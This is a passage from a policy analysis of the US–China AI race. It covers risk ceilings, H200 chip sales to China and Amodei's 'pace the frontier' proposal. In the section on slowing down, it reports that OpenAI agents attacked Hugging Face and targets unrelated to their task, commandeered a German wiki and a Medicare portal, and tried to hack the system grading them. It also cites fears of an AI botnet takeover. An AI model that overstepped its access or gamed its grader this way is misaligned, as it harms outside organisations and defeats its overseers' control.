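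The estimate is rough, and Alexander openly favors such rules. It also captures financial costs better than delays. A required two-month wait for approval could cost companies little money and still use up a third to a half of a four-to-six-month lead, at least for models on public sale. But the estimate is reasonable for the disclosure and testing rules he describes. If dropping them raised the chance of winning from 50 to 50.5 percent, the threshold would be 1 percent even if losing were worth 0, and 0.1 percent if losing were worth 80.

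Much stricter limits would delay progress more, but perhaps by less than people expect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates programming for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. If a company cuts the share of its compute that it uses to make models more capable from 50 to 25 percent, the period lasts 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the company keeps getting more chips in the meantime, and because doubling its chips would less than double the speed of its research. Four months is still about as long as the American lead in the summer of 2026, so a country that did this alone could lose its lead. The figures come from an illustrative scenario and do not describe any real company.

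In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri criticizes the broader belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. This belief assumes that the lead will last, that rules slow developers down, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. In the threshold formula, the difference between *W* and *L* is smaller if the lead soon disappears, and the difference between *q* and *p* is smaller if rules barely slow developers down. If deregulation makes attacks and accidents more likely, *r* is higher.

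Abiri is most convincing about danger, since a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen threatens the country that built it too. He is less convincing about speed. He argues that clear rules often help innovation, but relies heavily on environmental law, where studies generally find small effects on competitiveness. AI models improve faster than cars, so a six-month wait for approval could set an AI company further behind its rivals than it would a carmaker. He also uses out-of-date evidence that leads disappear, citing a fall in the performance gap from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.

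### Avoiding catastrophe as a condition

Under the threshold formula, a large enough prize can justify almost any danger. A government can instead cap the risk of catastrophe and choose the policy most likely to win among those that stay below the cap. Suppose it has three policies to choose from, and that winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0.

| Policy | Chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value if losing is worth 0 | Expected value if losing is worth 80 |
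|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 3% | 58.2 | 89.2 |
| Moderate | 55% | 0.4% | 54.8 | 90.6 |
| Slow | 50% | 0.1% | 50.0 | 89.9 |

With a ceiling of 0.5 percent, the government chooses the moderate policy. This policy also has the highest expected value if losing is worth 80. If losing is worth 0, the fast policy has a higher expected value, but the ceiling rules it out.

A ceiling on risk is worth having despite that drawback, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would destroy whatever the country hoped to gain by winning, since market share and faster growth are worthless to people who have lost control of their future. Second, a ceiling limits the damage from misjudging the value of losing. That mistake is easy to make, and companies that want fewer rules have an interest in making defeat sound terrible. An official who treats losing as worth 0 when it is worth 80 will accept nearly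 eight times too much risk.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

The ceiling on risk cannot be zero, because every policy carries some, and somebody has to estimate how much. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the group's worked example, the proposal cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Those figures are judgments rather than measurements, but anyone who believed them would need a much stricter cap to meet any limit in the table of criteria, since all of them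 are below 40 percent.

One country's ceiling also can't limit the risks its rival takes. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its competitors slow only part of the way. A ceiling therefore works best if both countries adopt it and each can check that the other is keeping to it.

Timing may matter as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the companies are level, both pause if their models are only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but both race if their models are far ahead. This is probably because, in the model, each further step past the safe level adds no more danger than the one before, and often less, so stopping late achieves little. Fudenberg and Koh think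 their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments would need to agree on a ceiling before their models got far ahead of safety research.

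## Two decisions judged by every definition: chip sales to China and a slower frontier

In late 2026, Washington faced decisions about whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China and whether developers should slow down at the frontier. Both depend heavily on what winning means. They also affect each other, because the more chips China has, the less time American developers can spend on safety without losing their lead.

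### Chip policy since 2022

American policy has changed direction several times since the first broad controls of October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits, in April, but reversed that decision three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

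Later in 2025, Trump approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Chinese companies received few H200s at first. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite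 US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips.

Whether selling advanced AI chips to China helps the United States win depends on the definition of winning. If winning means building the most capable models, the sales probably hurt, because they give Chinese labs more computing power. If it means having the world build on American technology, the sales may help, because they encourage Chinese developers to keep using American hardware and software. If it means military advantage, the sales carry the risk that China will use the chips for weapons or intelligence work.

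Two days later, the licensing rule for overseas data centers took effect. It applies to centers that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200 chips. Centers already doing so must obtain a license within 90 days to continue. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual because the bureau is part of the Commerce Department, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions.

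Bessent said on November 20 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license, but Chinese companies had placed few orders, AsiaOne reported. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By December 3, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defense bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

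### Huawei's revenue and China's models

At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei argued that selling chips to China is self-defeating even for someone who only wants market share, because the chips help Chinese developers improve the models that compete with American ones. Sriram Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technological progress, Axios reported. In Senate testimony for Anthropic that December, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

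Krishnan's argument works only if Chinese customers would otherwise have bought from Huawei. Suppose they want computing power equal to 500,000 H200s a year, and Huawei can make the equivalent of 100,000. If Nvidia sells them 200,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes. Huawei starts to lose sales only when Nvidia sells more than 400,000, and by then Chinese developers have all the computing power they want. So Washington can't take many sales from Huawei without first ending the chip shortage that holds back Chinese models.

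Chip sales could still hurt Huawei in other ways. Competition lowers the prices Huawei can charge, and engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips are not improving the software for Huawei's.

But Beijing also decides how many chips enter the country. It had refused most H200 deliveries before Nvidia stopped them. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. This suggests that Beijing takes Krishnan's argument seriously. The policy is therefore unlikely to work as he hoped, because Beijing can admit the chips its developers need most and keep out the ones that would hurt Huawei.

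Amodei's argument is more direct, though the effect depends on the size of the sale. If computing power at the frontier grows fourfold a year, giving Chinese developers 10 percent more of it equals about 25 days of growth, and giving them 50 percent more equals three and a half months.

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad may matter more than the H200s they buy. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. If that is right, the November rule on rentals will probably slow Chinese developers more than the end of H200 sales will.

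### Chip sales under the six criteria

Anyone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others should oppose the sales. More chips would let a Chinese company train a larger model or make better use of a stolen one. The benefit Krishnan expects would also come too late, since a weaker Huawei in 2031 is little use if the race ends in 2028. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* connects the whole system of controls to the belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins.

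A government that wants the largest lead in model capability should also refuse to sell chips to China, at least for the next few years. Over a decade, selling could become the better choice. If steady sales kept Huawei from catching up with Nvidia, China would have worse chips in 2036 than under a ban.

If winning means market share, the verdict on chip sales depends on what a government counts. An H200 in a Chinese data center counts as American under the test David Sacks proposed for global compute, but the tokens it produces usually come from a Chinese model. By revenue, the sales are a success, although Washington reduces that revenue by taking a share. If Nvidia bears the cost of a 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of sales, it loses $600 million it could have spent on research. Axios pointed out this inconsistency when the government first asked for a cut of China sales.

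Refusing to sell chips to China may cost Nvidia less than it seems. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's 2027 data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion. Nvidia replied that its total revenue would not suffer because it had a backlog of orders for newer chips. If other customers will buy everything Nvidia can make, its main loss from leaving China would be its foothold there rather than revenue.

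If winning means military advantage, the case for blocking chip sales to China depends on the number of chips. An army can run a good model on a few thousand chips, which China could get from Huawei or smugglers even if Washington blocked sales. Larger numbers matter most in cyber operations, because they let more AI agents search for flaws at once. A government that wants a military advantage should therefore refuse large sales, but should expect to gain little from blocking small ones.

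Chip sales to China hardly affect US productivity. Even $2.4 billion a quarter is only about 0.03 percent of US output. American firms that use cheap Chinese models would gain slightly if those models improved.

The sales also have little direct effect on standards and rules, since selling chips doesn't win committee votes. Frequent policy changes probably do more harm than either choice. The November rule added license requirements for Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Companies there now have another reason to look for a supplier whose rules change less often.

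### When both sides accept the same facts

Suppose two officials agree that selling 200,000 H200s would earn Nvidia $6 billion, cost Huawei $1 billion in sales and shorten the American lead in models by a month. The official who wants market share approves the sale, and the one who wants the most capable models refuses it. More research on chips would not settle their disagreement, because they already accept the same estimates.

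A third official, who cares about both goals, has to decide how much a month of lead is worth in dollars. If this official counts Huawei's loss as an equal American gain, the commercial benefit is $7 billion, so the sale is worthwhile only if a month of lead is worth less than that. Someone who thinks the lead will soon be decisive would value the month far higher, while someone who expects developers to copy each advance within months might value it at almost nothing.

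Krishnan and Amodei could also agree on the effects of chip sales and still disagree about whether to allow them, because the effects would come at different times. The chips would help Chinese models within a year or so, while the damage to Huawei would build up over many years. Someone who expects AI to transform the balance of power by 2028 therefore has good reason to side with Amodei, while someone who expects slow change over decades can reasonably side with Krishnan.

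### The proposal to slow down

The second decision became urgent after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into outside computer systems. In the best-known case, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its work. OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of such activity, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

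The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that was more capable and no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also believed that progress had accelerated drastically since the summer because AI was getting better at building its successors.

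On September 12, Amodei proposed to pace the frontier, which means developing AI below the greatest possible speed so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
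3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not propose to stop training them. In his view, developers would not have known how to use a pause in 2023, when others had called for one. He compared studying the weak models of that period to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

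Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, agreed too, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had already asked the government to develop the means to slow the technology.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". His argument that the United States should stay ahead of China assumes that the country would lose its lead if it slowed down, which Amodei denies.

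Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies should not set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to go public, so a limit on everyone's speed might protect its position. That is a good reason to put the limits in law and let outsiders enforce them.

Amodei moved in that direction in November, when he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how far AI could improve itself without human control. He still rejected a full pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

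### Forethought's case that slowing down is affordable

Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organization, assumes that pacing would improve safety and asks whether the United States is in a position to do it. Parrack's version of pacing would limit the compute that companies use for frontier research but let them deploy AI as widely as they like.

The argument is that the main American advantage is compute, where the United States leads China by about 9 to 1, a figure close to other estimates. China would need years to close that gap, whereas the American lead in research is only a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, so it can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so at equal capability the lab's research might go about 1.9 times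 as fast rather than 3.5.

Those two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If so, the American lab could give up a large share of its research compute and still keep pace:

| Compute the American lab spends on research, in multiples of the Chinese lab's | Its research speed, in multiples of the Chinese lab's | Share of its compute left for other uses |
|---|---|---|
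| 3.5 | 1.9 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |

By this estimate, the United States could take the extra year that Amodei wants and still do research faster than the Chinese lab. If American developers took three years over work that would otherwise take two, they would go at two-thirds of full speed, which is still about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese lab. They would stay ahead in speed during a slowdown of this size as long as their full speed was more than 1.5 times the Chinese lab's, which takes about 2.25 times as much compute.

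Parrack adds that pacing might not delay development at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and more careful development might have avoided some of these delays. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, and any lead is unreliable without that protection.

Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, Parrack calculates that the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment. But this advantage is easy to overstate. If three American labs each matched the Chinese research effort, the ratio would fall to 15. Much of that compute would also go to serving ordinary customers around the world, and having more AI defenders than attackers does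 not protect a hospital that never installs security updates.

The main weakness of the argument is that the measured gap does not fit the 1.9 figure. If American research had been going almost twice as fast, the lead would have grown by nearly a month every month. Instead, it was probably shorter in the summer of 2026 than its earlier average of seven months, partly because Chinese developers copy American work.

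This copying could make the American lead shrink more slowly during a US slowdown, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Suppose both countries advance at the same speed, with the United States four months ahead, and American developers then halve their speed. If Chinese progress were entirely independent, the lead would last eight months. If half of Chinese progress came from following American models, China would slow to three-quarters speed and the lead would last 16 months.

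### Three ways the argument could fail

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies cannot. Four Chinese labs of the size in the estimate would together have slightly more compute than the leading American lab, and could overtake it even if it didn't slow down. American companies could pool theirs too, but competition law would make that harder.

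A failure of export controls would be more serious. If sales, smuggling or rentals doubled the Chinese lab's compute, the American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and its research would be about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese lab's. If the American lab then slowed to two-thirds speed, it would be slower than the Chinese lab. Large chip sales therefore reduce the time available for pacing, which is why Amodei wants pacing and export controls together.

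The third danger is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the gap can be wrong by a couple of months, and Chinese companies may be keeping their best models secret. American developers would probably notice a slowly shrinking lead in time to speed up again, but they would have much less time if a Chinese company automated its research and began to improve its models quickly.

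The case for a modest slowdown is therefore fairly strong as long as the American advantage in compute lasts. The case for a long slowdown, or for one combined with large chip sales, is much weaker.

### Slowing down alone or together

If reaching AGI first brings permanent dominance, slowing down alone is reasonable only for someone who trusts the US compute advantage to preserve its lead. An official who thinks the lead is a few months and could vanish should refuse. Slowing down together with China is more attractive, because it need not change who gets there first and makes it more likely that the winner can control what it has built. But the temptation to cheat is also greatest under this definition, since the cheater could gain permanent dominance.

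Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by saying that AI may escape human control while assuming that the United States would control its own leading AI. Amodei can answer that pacing AI development is meant to make such control more likely, but that answer works only if the United States uses its lead to slow down.

A country that wants a lead in capability will shrink that lead by slowing down while its rival does not, unless its compute advantage makes up for the delay. If both countries slow down, the lead can grow when measured in time even though the gap in capability stays the same. Suppose both halve their pace, from 14 points a year to 7 on Epoch AI's index, and the American lead stays at 5 points. That lead would grow from a little over four months to more than eight.

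Market share would change little either way, though some demanding customers might move to a Chinese model if only American developers slowed down.

The US military would lose little if the United States slowed down alone, except in cyber operations, where China might soon have a better model. A mutual slowdown would protect both countries' networks, but only if neither military secretly kept a more powerful model.

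Slowing down would reduce productivity by about the same amount whether one country did it or both did. A one-year delay would cost the United States up to about $168 billion a year in lost output, twice the estimate for a six-month delay. An accident as costly as the one Amodei fears would cancel out at least a year of the growth gained by moving faster.

Pacing could help the United States set rules, because other countries might copy a working system of outside evaluators. A mutual slowdown would be a rule that both countries had written. But some people in Washington think winning means having fewer rules and would count either result as a defeat.

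### The "super intelligence" dialogue

The United States and China already have a forum in which they could discuss a mutual slowdown. After Xi's visit in September, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese text called it an AI dialogue instead. China described the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

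The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese government portal instead of an Australian one, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick call could have corrected that, if Beijing believed the explanation. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

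In November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By November 17, two days before the leaders met again, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

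At that meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. They also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. They left their dispute over chips unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

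Nothing the two governments have announced limits the speed of development or lets either one inspect the other's data centers. The dialogue could fairly soon reduce the danger that one side misreads an accident. A mutual slowdown would require much more, beginning with a way for each country to check how the other uses its largest chip clusters.

### The verdicts compared

The table gives the choice that best serves each criterion. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a disputed fact, given in the last column.

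| Victory criterion | Sell H200s to China? | Slow down alone? | Slow down together? | Disputed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | No | No* | Yes* | Whether the compute advantage would preserve the lead, and whether each side could detect cheating |
| Leading on model capability | No* | Only modestly* | Yes | Whether sales would hold Huawei back for long, and how much of China's progress comes from copying |
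| Supplying most of the world's AI | Yes by chips, no by tokens* | Yes, at little cost | Yes | How much the chips improve Chinese models |
| Gaining a military advantage | Not in large numbers | Yes, except for cyber operations* | Yes* | How soon China could build a better hacking model, and whether either army would hide one |
| Raising productivity at home | Makes little difference | Yes, at a small cost* | Yes, at a small cost* | Whether automated research would greatly speed up growth |
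| Setting the standards and rules | Makes little difference | Yes* | Yes | Whether other countries would copy American safety rules |
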